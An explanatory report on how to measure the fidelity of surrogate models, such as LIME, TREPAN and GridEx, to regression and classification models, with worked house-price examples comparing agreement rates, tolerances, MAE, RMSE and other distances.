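# Measuring how faithfully a surrogate explains a regression model

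## Surrogate explanations and the meaning of fidelity

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one to help people understand how the complicated one behaves. The complicated model, called the target model and written f, takes an input x, such as the description of a house, and returns a prediction f(x). If the prediction is one of a few labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", the task is classification and f is a classifier. If the prediction is a number, such as a sale price, the task is regression. In both cases, f was trained on past examples with known true outcomes, written y. Target models are often neural networks with too many parameters for anyone to follow a prediction through them by hand.

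The surrogate, g, is a type of model that people can follow, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear formula with a few terms. It differs from other simple models in its training data. As Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, the target model trains on (X, y) and the surrogate on (X, f(X)). The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, which uses car insurance pricing as its example, describes three steps: training a complex model on the underlying data, choosing a new dataset and computing the complex model's predictions for it, and training a readable model with those predictions, rather than the true outcomes, as its target.

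Fidelity is how closely g's predictions match f's. For a classifier, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which both models give the same label. When the predictions are numbers, counting exact matches is of little use, so a measure of distance has to replace the agreement rate. Several distance measures are possible, and they can rank the same surrogates differently.

### Global and local surrogates

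A global surrogate covers all inputs. Suppose f prices houses from forty features. A small regression tree fitted to its predictions might have three leaves, giving 220 thousand euros for houses under 80 square metres, 300 thousand for those from 80 to 120 square metres, and 380 thousand for larger ones. Each leaf value is the mean of f's predictions for the houses in that leaf, so the tree summarises f and not the housing market. The tree takes only a few seconds to read, but it omits everything f does with gardens, age and location.

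A local surrogate describes f only near one input. For a flat that f prices at 240 thousand euros, the surrogate might be a linear formula that adds 2.5 thousand for each extra square metre and subtracts 6 thousand for each extra kilometre from the centre. The formula is not meant to hold for very different inputs, such as a country villa.

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME generates many variations z of the input x, obtains f(z) for each, and weights each variation by its closeness to x. It then looks for the linear model g that makes this sum small:

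Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. In the paper, g works on a simplified copy of z, such as a list of which words a text contains. To keep g readable, LIME limits it to at most K terms. It picks them with the Lasso, a regression method that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and then fits the remaining weights by least squares. The paper's worked examples are classifiers, but f still returns a number, the probability of a class, so the method applies to regression unchanged.

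Ribeiro and colleagues note that fidelity near x does not imply fidelity everywhere, because a feature that matters to f overall may hardly matter around x, and vice versa. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the choice as a three-way trade-off between the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage, meaning the size of the region it describes. In one demonstration, they fitted simple linear classifiers to a neural network over smaller and smaller circles around a single point. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, but the coefficient of one feature went from positive to negative, so the wide and narrow surrogates implied opposite effects for that feature. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six local methods and finds that they differ mainly in how they choose this neighbourhood.

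### Three comparisons

Comparing the surrogate g with the target model f measures the surrogate's fidelity. Comparing f with y measures the target model's accuracy, and comparing g with y measures the surrogate's accuracy. These measures are easy to confuse, partly because the arithmetic is the same. Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini (2021) note in *GridEx* that researchers score both fidelity and predictive performance with whatever function they used for the target model, such as the mean absolute error for a regression model. If a surrogate has an average error of 12 thousand euros, the reader needs to know whether that error was measured against f or y.

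One also cannot work out the fidelity from the two models' accuracies. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, trained a neural network to predict whether a molecule inhibits a liver enzyme, and fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions. The network was right on 76.4% of molecules and the tree on 71.8%. With two possible labels, these accuracies are compatible with any agreement rate from about 48%, if the two models never err on the same molecule, to about 95%, if the tree repeats all of the network's mistakes.

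Craven and Shavlik measured all three numbers in the mid-1990s. Their paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. They tested it on four classification tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and guessing the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last can be calculated from them because, with two classes, exactly one of the tree and the network is right whenever they disagree.

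| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity of tree to network | Share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

The promoter tree matches the true labels more often than it matches the network it is meant to explain. It predicts promoters fairly well, and better than the heart-disease tree predicts heart disease, but it matches its own network less closely. The match is worst on the network's errors, where an explanation would be most useful. The tree fails to reproduce three in five of them, so it would be a poor guide for a biologist trying to learn when the network goes wrong.

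The same thing happens when the prediction is a number. Suppose f prices a house at 360 thousand euros because it gives too much weight to swimming pools, and the house sells for 300 thousand. A surrogate g that predicts 305 thousand is close to the sale price, but it doesn't help the owner understand why f predicted 360 thousand. If g predicted every sale price perfectly, its distance from f on each house would equal f's error on that house. g would then be an excellent model of the market, but it would hide every mistake f makes.

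The surrogate's accuracy still matters when the surrogate is meant to replace the target model, because someone wants readable predictions and not an explanation of unreadable ones. In that case, the relevant comparison is between g and y. Johansson and colleagues describe the hope that a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data, so a tree may learn more from the network's answers than from the raw examples. TREPAN's results fit that hope. Its trees were more accurate on all four tasks than those of C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm trained directly on the data, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. When the surrogate is meant as an explanation, g should be compared with f, and Johansson and colleagues call a low-fidelity surrogate used this way "at best, not very useful, and at worst misleading".

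### From rule extraction to local surrogates

TREPAN came out of rule extraction, research that tried to turn trained neural networks into rules that people could check. Several early methods searched for such rules directly. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem. Real examples with true outcomes are scarce, but a trained network can label any number of invented inputs.

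Before choosing each split in its tree, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs, some real and some generated, all labelled by the network. It also used fidelity to choose which node to expand next. It multiplied the share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, then expanded the node with the highest product. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 20% disagreement, scores 0.06 and is expanded before one that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.05. Because TREPAN used only the network's inputs and outputs, it could in principle explain any other opaque classifier too.

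Measuring fidelity for regression was awkward from the start. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, applied TREPAN to a network that forecast daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The network's output was continuous, so Craven turned the extraction into a classification task, predicting only whether the network forecast a rise or a fall. The tree's fidelity reached nearly 80% with its first node and then barely improved as the tree grew, which Craven called disappointing. Yet when Craven simulated trading on the predictions over the 216 days of test data, the tree's profit-and-loss curve closely followed the network's. Craven attributed this to most of the network's forecasts being close to zero, where a tiny difference can turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The tree did better on the large forecasts.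 If this explanation is right, the agreement rate understated how well the tree had captured the network, because it counted trivial differences around zero as complete failures.

When Sabbatini and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they found that most extraction algorithms still handled classifiers. They could name only a few designed for regression models, among them ITER, which their own GridEx extends. By then LIME, which fits numerical outputs by design, had made local surrogates popular.

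Comparing outputs is now a standard test of a surrogate, whatever its type. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed automatic measures of explanation quality, which need no human subjects. They found 362 publications that proposed such a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The group that compares a surrogate's outputs with the target model's has 34 publications, the earliest from 1995, while the median group has five. Only three publications proposed checking whether the surrogate and target model reach their predictions for similar reasons. These counts leave out papers that only reuse a measure, so they show what researchers propose better than they show everyday practice.

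Dembinsky and colleagues also distinguish fidelity from accuracy, and leave accuracy off their list of what makes a good explanation. They use "fidelity" more broadly than this report does, to mean that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and matching outputs is one of several ways to test for that. Their many measures of output matching include accuracy, mean squared error and correlation, with no consensus on which is best. They warn that methods for building surrogates often optimise the same measure later used to evaluate the result, which may make any of these measures unreliable as a check.

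### Six houses

A small invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A target model f predicts the prices of six houses, and three surrogates, A, B and C, approximate its predictions. All figures are in thousands of euros.

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 | House 5 | House 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model f | 200 | 240 | 280 | 320 | 360 | 400 |
| Surrogate A | 210 | 230 | 290 | 310 | 370 | 390 |
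| Surrogate B | 200 | 240 | 280 | 320 | 360 | 340 |
| Surrogate C | 210 | 250 | 290 | 330 | 370 | 410 |

The table has no row for the true sale prices because fidelity does not depend on them. If f were badly wrong about all six houses, a surrogate that matched its predictions exactly would be just as wrong but still perfectly faithful.

Surrogate A is off by 10 on every house, alternately too high and too low. Surrogate C is also off by 10 every time, but always too high, so it gets the difference in price between any two houses exactly right. Surrogate B matches f exactly on five houses but prices the sixth 60 too low, which puts it below the fifth, although f prices it 40 above. A buyer choosing between two of the houses and a bank lending against the sixth have reason to disagree about which surrogate is most faithful to f.

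## Why counting agreements works for labels but not for numbers

If the target model sorted houses into types, such as flats, terraces and villas, the buyer and the bank could settle their disagreement by counting. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the agreement rate is

agreement rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of measures for comparing two networks, lists the complement of this rate, the share of inputs on which the labels differ. Researchers also call that share churn or jitter, and the survey puts its popularity down to its simplicity and interpretability.

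The agreement rate has several convenient properties:

- It lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means a perfect match.
- It has no unit, so a figure for a spam filter and a figure for a heart diagnosis are on the same scale.
- It gives a verdict on each case, because the surrogate either reproduces the label or does not.
- Nobody has to decide how close is close enough.

Checking whether the surrogate agrees with the target model on a case requires running both models on it. As Johansson and colleagues point out, the agreement rate on a test set does not indicate whether the two models will agree on a particular new case. A doctor who knows that the rate is 94% still does not know whether the models will agree on the next patient.

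### Exact matches between numbers

None of these conveniences carries over to prices. Surrogate B matches f exactly on five of the six houses, while A and C never do, but B's matches occur only because the example uses round numbers. A real model might price a house at 238,914.27 euros, and a surrogate tree with three leaves can return only three different prices. An exact match would be an accident, so nearly every surrogate would score close to zero, whether it was good or bad. If B's first five predictions were each one euro higher, its score would fall from 5/6 to 0/6, the same score it would get if they were 100,000 euros higher, even though a one-euro difference wouldn't matter to a buyer.

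The gap, |f(x) − g(x)|, distinguishes a difference of one euro from one of 100,000, but it has no upper limit and is measured in euros. It also needs a threshold: a gap of 10,000 euros on house 3 counts as agreement or disagreement only once someone decides how much 10,000 euros matters.

Definitions of fidelity therefore tend to use a different formula for regression models. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) counts equal labels for classifiers but averages a relative difference for regression models. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) lists mean squared error and the share of unexplained variance as common choices. *Petal-X* (2024), which fits linear surrogates to a model of cardiovascular risk, says that evaluating fidelity involves choosing a metric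 and deciding how high the score must be for the surrogate to count as reliable. Most people overlook the choice of metric when the model predicts labels.

### Counting near misses

An obvious fix is to count near misses as agreements. With a tolerance t, the score becomes the share of inputs on which |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ t. The score again lies between 0 and 1, and each house counts as either an agreement or a disagreement. The unit still matters, though, because t is measured in it and someone has to choose t.

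Raising t from 5 to 10 reverses the ranking of the surrogates, although their predictions stay the same. At t = 5, B scores 5/6 and A and C score 0/6. At t = 10, A and C score 6/6 and B still scores 5/6.

Bi and Bennett, in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves* (2003), describe the same dilemma for models that predict true outcomes. A modeller might want a model that fits almost every point loosely, like A and C, or one that fits most points tightly but misses a few very badly, like B. Bi and Bennett note that there is no way to pick the tolerance in advance, so they plot the score at every tolerance. If one model's curve lies above another's throughout, it ranks higher whatever the tolerance. Here the curves cross. B scores higher at tolerances below 10, A and C score higher from 10 until just below 60, and all three score 6/6 from 60 upward. A and C have identical curves because the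 count ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low.

When near misses count as agreement, two surrogates can also agree with f but not with each other. For house 2, f predicts 240, surrogate A predicts 230 and surrogate C predicts 250. At t = 10, A and C both agree with f, but they differ from each other by 20. This can't happen with labels, because two surrogates that give the same label as f must give the same label as each other.

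Bi and Bennett reasonably argue for tolerating small errors because most regression data are inexact, for instance because of measurement error. A sale price depends partly on how well the buyer haggled, so it makes little sense to blame a model for missing it by a few hundred euros. This reason does not apply when the surrogate's target is f, because anyone with access to f can compute f(x) exactly. The tolerance then needs some other justification.

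Researchers sometimes set the error tolerance, ε, from the surrogates' own losses. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) start with hundreds of local surrogates and select a few that can together stand in for the target model. They call a surrogate faithful for an input if its loss there is at most ε, and they measure coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one of the selected surrogates is faithful. In a demonstration on synthetic data, they set ε at the 10th percentile of all the losses they had computed. This makes the threshold relative to the pool of surrogates, so if every surrogate were worse, ε would rise and larger losses would count as faithful.

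The exact value of ε mattered little for picking the handful, since the chosen sets had similar average losses over a wide range of values. Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared picking for coverage with picking for low average loss. Each rule did best on its own measure, though picking for low loss came surprisingly close on coverage.

### Sorting prices into classes

The other repair is to turn both models into classifiers, by calling every house below some price "cheap" and every other house "expensive", and compute the agreement rate. With a cut at 300 thousand euros, all three surrogates score 6/6. Surrogate B's error of 60 on house 6 doesn't count, because 340 and 400 are both expensive. With a cut at 285, A and C fall to 5/6, because they predict 290 for house 3 and f predicts 280. With a cut at 350, B falls to 5/6, because 340 is now cheap and 400 is still expensive.

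| Counting rule (thousands of euros) | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0/6 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
| Gap of at most 5 | 0/6 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
| Gap of at most 10 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Gap of at most 60 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Same side of 285 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 |
| Same side of 300 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Same side of 350 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

Someone who prefers B can report the result for 285, someone who prefers A can report the result for 350, and both figures would be correct.

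A cut produces a disagreement on a house exactly when it falls between the two predictions. For surrogate B and house 6, that is any cut between 340 and 400, a gap of 60. For surrogate A and house 3, it is any cut between 280 and 290, a gap of 10. If the cut were drawn at random from a range wide enough to include all the prices, the chance of a disagreement on each house would be proportional to its gap. The score from any single cut is therefore a crude and rather noisy measurement of the gaps. Similarly, Bi and Bennett show that, for tolerances, the area above their curve approximates the mean error. Averaging over the possible cuts or tolerances, instead of choosing one, therefore leads back to measuring the average gap.

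### Thresholds that come from a decision

Sometimes a real decision depends on the threshold. Suppose the bank orders a second valuation for every house whose predicted price is above 300 thousand euros. The clerk who places these orders is in effect using f as a classifier, so the agreement rate at 300 is the right measure. The score of 6/6 is fair for all three surrogates, since each would lead the clerk to the same decision as f on every house.

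The same cut would be wrong for a colleague who lends 80% of the predicted price. On house 6, that colleague would lend 320 thousand euros using f's prediction and 272 thousand using B's, but the agreement rate at 300 thousand counts the two predictions as agreeing because both are above the cut. A cut is legitimate if the user only needs to know which side of it the prediction falls on.

Craven's exchange-rate forecasts are a borderline case. Splitting them at zero matches the trader's choice between buying and selling, but the trader's profit also depends on how far the rate moves, which is lost in the split. The tree's agreement rate was therefore a poor guide to its simulated profits.

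For a buyer who always leaves a margin of 10 thousand euros for negotiation, a surrogate that stays within that tolerance of f is as good as f, but one that misses by 60 thousand isn't. Statistical methods can guarantee that the gap on a new case will probably stay below some bound, but the buyer still has to judge whether that bound is small enough.

In *Calibrated Explanations for Regression*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) let the user choose the threshold. They point out that regression has no predefined classes, and that people often apply explanation methods designed for classifiers to it because specialised ones are lacking. With their method, a user can pick any threshold and get the probability that the true value lies below it, along with the features that raise or lower this probability. A buyer with a budget of 300 thousand euros and one with 350 thousand can therefore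 use different thresholds with the same model. When Löfström and colleagues tested the speed and stability of their method on Californian house prices, they had no buyers to choose thresholds, so they used the middle of the price range for every house. That seems fine for timing an algorithm, but as a test of fidelity it would have the same weakness as the cut at 285.

Anyone who uses a threshold should also fix it before looking at the scores, because with six houses and three surrogates, a few minutes of searching is enough to find a rule that favours A or another that favours B.

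### The distance inside the agreement rate

The agreement rate may look like an alternative to measuring distances, but it is itself one minus an average distance:

agreement rate = 1 − (1/n) · Σ d(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)), where d(a, b) = 0 if a = b, and 1 otherwise

This d is the 0-1 distance. It is the default for classifiers because labels such as "flat", "terrace" and "villa" leave little choice of distance. If the labels have no order and the measure treats them all alike, every pair of different labels must be the same distance apart, and setting that distance to 1 only fixes the scale.

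Treating all pairs of different prices alike would ignore how far apart they are. It is more sensible for the distance d to depend on the gap between two prices and grow with it, but infinitely many distances do this, including the gap itself, its square and its square root. The tolerance count uses another distance, which is 0 for gaps up to t and 1 for larger ones.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) addresses the related problem of deciding which machine-made labels to accept without human checking. Its method for classifiers extends to regression once the user supplies a loss function and a tolerance ε. Classification is the special case in which the loss is the 0-1 distance and ε is zero. The paper reports regression results for sentiment scores and predicted protein structures at several values of ε.

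So regression calls for an explicit choice of distance, which classification normally makes by default.

### Problems with counting labels

Even for labels, the agreement rate is often a poor measure because it treats all disagreements alike. When the labels have an order, such as "low risk", "medium risk" and "high risk", confusing low with high is presumably worse than confusing low with medium.

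It can also be high by chance. Suppose that f marks 50 of 1,000 emails as spam. A surrogate that never marks anything as spam agrees with f on 950 emails, or 95%, and has learned nothing about how f recognises spam. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected if the two models assigned labels independently, each keeping its overall share of every label. For the surrogate that never reports spam, pₑ = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95, so κ is zero. Now take a surrogate that also marks 50 emails as spam, 25 of them the same ones as f. It too agrees with f on 950 emails, but pₑ is 0.95 · 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.905, so κ is about 0.47. Dembinsky and colleagues found another remedy in their review, which is to calculate fidelity separately for each class. Among the emails that f marks as spam, the first surrogate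 agrees with f on 0% and the second on 50%.

Two models may also agree often simply because both are accurate. If both are right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of cases. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a measure that corrects for this by placing the observed disagreement on a scale from the lowest to the highest value that the two error rates allow. When there are two classes and the surrogate is less accurate than its target model, the result equals the share of the target model's mistakes that the surrogate does not repeat. That share is about 60% for TREPAN's promoter tree and 17% for its voting tree.

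The most fundamental problem is that a label often comes from cutting a number at a threshold. Many classifiers compute a probability for each class and report the most likely class. With two classes, this means a cut at 0.5, which has the same defects as the cuts between cheap and expensive houses. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) notes that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, while 0.51 and 0.49 get different ones.

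*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) contains a worked example with two models, three items and three possible labels. The models choose the same label for every item, so kappa is 1, its highest value. But they distribute the remaining probability very differently, and a chance-corrected measure that uses the full probabilities is −0.128, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

The remedy is to measure the distance between the probabilities themselves. Burger uses the squared difference, (g(x) − f(x))², and interprets it using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A higher score is worse. If we assume, for the sake of comparison, that the event occurs with the probability f assigns to it, then g's score is on average exactly (g(x) − f(x))² higher than f's. For a surrogate that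 gives 0.99 where f gives 0.51, the average difference is about 0.23 per case.

Seppäläinen and colleagues use the mean squared error for regression, but for classifiers they use the squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of class probabilities:

H² = ½ · Σ (√f_c − √g_c)²

The sum runs over the classes, and f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the two models give to class c. H² is 0 if the models give identical probabilities and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes. If both models always give a single class probability 1, H² therefore equals the 0-1 distance, and one minus its average is the agreement rate.

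| f's probability | g's probability | 0-1 distance between labels | Squared difference | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0041 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.024 |

Both distances correct the absurd results in the first two rows, but they differ in the last two. The squared difference is the same for a step from 0.51 to 0.60 as for a step from 0.01 to 0.10, while the squared Hellinger distance is about six times as large for the second step. If the probabilities are risks of a rare disease, overstating a risk tenfold may well be the more serious error, which would favour the Hellinger distance.

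Seppäläinen and colleagues give a more practical reason for their choice, which is that it is numerically more stable than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative from information theory. That divergence becomes infinite when g gives zero probability to a class to which f gives a nonzero probability, and a small decision tree can easily do this. A single such case would make the average over thousands of inputs infinite. H² never exceeds 1, so no single case can dominate the average in this way. Gaps between house prices have no upper limit, and how much one very large gap should count depends on the distance chosen.

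## Absolute and squared gaps between predictions

The two most common gap measures differ in how much weight they give to large gaps. Let dᵢ be the signed difference g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ) for input i, so that the gap is |dᵢ|. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the gaps as they are, while the root mean squared error (RMSE) squares them first:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |dᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) · Σ dᵢ²]

One gap of 60 thousand euros counts as much as six gaps of 10 thousand in the MAE, but as much as 36 of them in the RMSE, because the RMSE squares each gap. The square root then turns squared euros back into euros. Some papers omit the root and report the mean squared error (MSE), which ranks surrogates in the same order. Here "error" means distance from f, not from the true outcomes.

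Three more summaries use the same differences. The median gap is the middle one in order of size, or the average of the middle two. The largest gap is the worst case. The mean signed difference, (1/n) · Σ dᵢ, keeps the signs, so overpricing one house cancels underpricing another and only the overall tilt remains. For the six houses, in thousands of euros, the results are:

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
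|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| RMSE | 10 | 24.5 | 10 |
| Median gap | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Largest gap | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Mean signed difference | 0 | −10 | +10 |

The three surrogates have the same MAE, and for some users this makes them equally faithful. Suppose an agency quotes g's prices and owes its client 1 euro for every 100 euros of difference between a quote and f's price. The gaps add up to 60 thousand euros for each, so the agency owes 600 euros whichever surrogate it uses.

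The bank that lends against house 6 should look at the largest gap, because the average over six houses can be small even if the gap for house 6 is 60 thousand euros. A town that taxes the houses on their total value needs the mean signed difference instead. f's prices add up to 1.8 million euros. A's add up to the same total, B's to 60 thousand less, and C's to 60 thousand more.

The median gap measures how closely g follows f on a typical house. It is also easy to abuse, since B scores a perfect 0 and would still score 0 if it mispriced a second house by 60 thousand euros. On Bi and Bennett's curve, the median gap is roughly the tolerance at which half of the houses count as agreements, and the largest gap is the tolerance at which all of them do.

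The RMSE fits cases where doubling a gap more than doubles the harm, for instance because a buyer and seller can resolve a small discrepancy by haggling but a large one prevents the sale. It is never smaller than the MAE and never larger than √n times the MAE. With six houses and an MAE of 10, it lies between 10 and 24.5. A and C are at the bottom of this range because each has equal gaps on all six houses, and B is at the top because its entire gap comes from one house. Over 10,000 houses the upper limit is 100 times the MAE, so with an MAE of 10 thousand euros the RMSE can be as high as 1 million euros. Reporting both figures shows how unevenly the gaps are spread.

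### Offset and scatter

A and C have the same MAE, RMSE, median gap and largest gap, although C's mistake is much easier to repair. A short calculation separates the two. Write m for the mean signed difference and split each difference into m and the remainder, dᵢ = m + (dᵢ − m). Squaring and averaging gives

(1/n) · Σ dᵢ² = m² + 2m · (1/n) · Σ (dᵢ − m) + (1/n) · Σ (dᵢ − m)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the differences. Hence

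mean squared gap = (mean signed difference)² + variance of the differences

| | Mean squared gap | Squared mean difference | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Surrogate B | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| Surrogate C | 100 | 100 | 0 |

All of C's mean squared gap comes from a constant offset, so subtracting 10 from each of its predicted prices makes it match f exactly. A has no constant offset, and all of its mean squared gap comes from scatter.

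Only the scatter matters to a buyer choosing between two houses, because the surrogate's error on the price difference between houses i and j is dᵢ − dⱼ, and any constant offset cancels. If the buyer picks the two houses at random, with repeats allowed, the mean square of this error is twice the variance, which comes to 200 for A, 1,000 for B and 0 for C. For example, f and C both price house 2 at 40 thousand euros more than house 1, but A prices it at only 20 thousand more.

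B has an offset of −10. Adding 10 to all of its prices to correct this lowers the mean squared gap from 600 to 500 but raises the MAE from 10 to 16.7, because five predictions that matched the model's exactly are now 10 too high and the sixth is still 50 too low. Whether the correction is an improvement depends on the measure, and the same conflict arises whenever an algorithm fits a surrogate.

### How the measure shapes the surrogate

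Suppose one leaf of a surrogate tree contains five houses, for which f predicts prices of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 600 thousand euros. The surrogate must predict the same price, c, for all five. What should c be?

The decomposition above gives a mean squared gap of (c − 200)² + 40,000, since f's prices have a mean of 200 and a variance of 40,000. This is smallest when c is the mean, 200. The MAE is smallest when c is the median, 100. Raising c by 1 anywhere between 100 and 600 adds 1 to four of the gaps and takes 1 off the fifth, so their total rises by 3. The largest gap is smallest when c is 350, halfway between the lowest and highest prices.

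| Price given by the leaf | MAE | RMSE | Largest gap | Mean signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (median) | 100 | 223.6 | 500 | −100 |
| 200 (mean) | 160 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| 350 (midpoint) | 250 | 250 | 250 | +150 |

Each price is the best of the three on the measure it minimises, but not on the other two. The three prices also explain the same model differently. The leaf at 200 matches f's total for the five houses, but f gives no house that price. The leaf at 100 matches f exactly on four houses but does not reflect its price for the fifth. If f priced the fifth at 6 million euros instead of 600 thousand, the median would stay at 100, while the mean would rise to 1,280.

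Linear surrogates behave the same way. LIME minimises a weighted sum of squared gaps, so a few variations on which f gives extreme values can change its coefficients substantially. Ranking surrogates by RMSE also favours those fitted by minimising squared gaps, while ranking them by MAE favours those fitted by minimising absolute gaps. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about the general problem of using the same measure for both fitting and evaluation.

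### What a small gap implies about accuracy

MAE and RMSE have a property that links the surrogate's fidelity to its accuracy. On a number line, going from g's prediction to the sale price y by way of f's prediction can't be shorter than going directly:

|g(x) − y| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y|

This is the triangle inequality. Averaging both sides over the same houses gives

MAE(g, y) ≤ MAE(g, f) + MAE(f, y)

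The RMSE needs one more step. Write a for g(x) − f(x) and b for f(x) − y, so that a + b is the surrogate's error against the sale price. Then

mean of (a + b)² = mean of a² + 2 · mean of ab + mean of b²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of ab is at most RMSE(g, f) · RMSE(f, y). The right-hand side is therefore at most (RMSE(g, f) + RMSE(f, y))², and taking roots gives

RMSE(g, y) ≤ RMSE(g, f) + RMSE(f, y)

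Exchanging the roles of f and g also shows that the surrogate's error is at least the target model's error minus the gap. If f's predictions are off from the sale prices by 25 thousand euros on average and the MAE between g and f is 10 thousand euros, g's predictions are off by between 15 and 35 thousand euros on average.

This guarantees that using g in place of f adds at most 10 thousand euros to the average error. However, g can still be inaccurate. If f is off by 100 thousand euros on average, a surrogate with the same gap is off by at least 90 thousand. The inequality also does not determine whether g is more or less accurate than f, and it holds only if all three averages use the same inputs.

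The surrogate's error is often well below the upper limit. When the surrogate's departures from f are unrelated to f's mistakes, the mean of ab is about zero and the squares of the two RMSEs add up. With an RMSE of 25 for f and 10 between the two models, the surrogate's RMSE is √(625 + 100), or about 26.9, so a gap of 10 raises the RMSE by less than 2. As with classifiers, similar accuracy is therefore only weak evidence of fidelity. If g tends to correct f's mistakes, as with the house whose swimming pool f overvalues, the mean of ab is negative and g may be more accurate than f.

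The largest gap obeys the triangle inequality, but not every summary of the gaps does. The mean signed difference satisfies an exact equality, because the mean of g − y is the mean of g − f plus the mean of f − y. The MSE can violate the inequality. If g is 10 above f and f is 10 above y on every house, the MSE is 100 between g and f and 100 between f and y, but 400 between g and y. The median gap can violate it too. If g exceeds f by 0, 0 and 30 on three houses, and f exceeds y by 30, 0 and 0 on the same houses, both median gaps are 0, but g's median error against the sale prices is 30.

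### ITER and GridEx

Researchers who extract readable models from regression models mostly use the MAE, the MSE or both. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) fits decision trees to several kinds of target model and measures fidelity by the MSE whenever the output is a number, including the continuous actions of a controller. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020) uses algebraic formulas as surrogates and reports three MSEs on five standard data sets: between surrogate and target model, between surrogate and data, and between target model and data.

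The best-documented line of work starts with *ITER* (Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen, 2006), which extracts rules such as "if the floor area is between 80 and 120 square metres and the centre is at most 3 kilometres away, predict 310 thousand euros". Each rule describes a box in the input space. ITER starts with one or more tiny boxes and expands them step by step, without overlap, until they fill the space, they can't grow further, or it reaches its step limit. The price in each rule is the average of f's predictions inside the box.

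Growing boxes from points wastes effort when there are many features, because most of the space is empty. In tests by Sabbatini and colleagues, ITER produced 329 boxes for data from a power plant, and only 16 of them contained any training example. Their own algorithm, GridEx, works from the outside in:

1. It starts with the smallest box that contains all the training inputs.
2. It cuts each side of the box into equal parts, usually two or three, and discards the boxes that are empty. Optionally, it makes more cuts along features that matter more to the output.
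3. It adds some random inputs to each remaining box, asks f to label them, and computes the standard deviation of f's predictions in the box.
4. If the standard deviation is at most a threshold θ, the box is finished. GridEx merges neighbouring boxes when the combined box would still meet the threshold, and cuts the others again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

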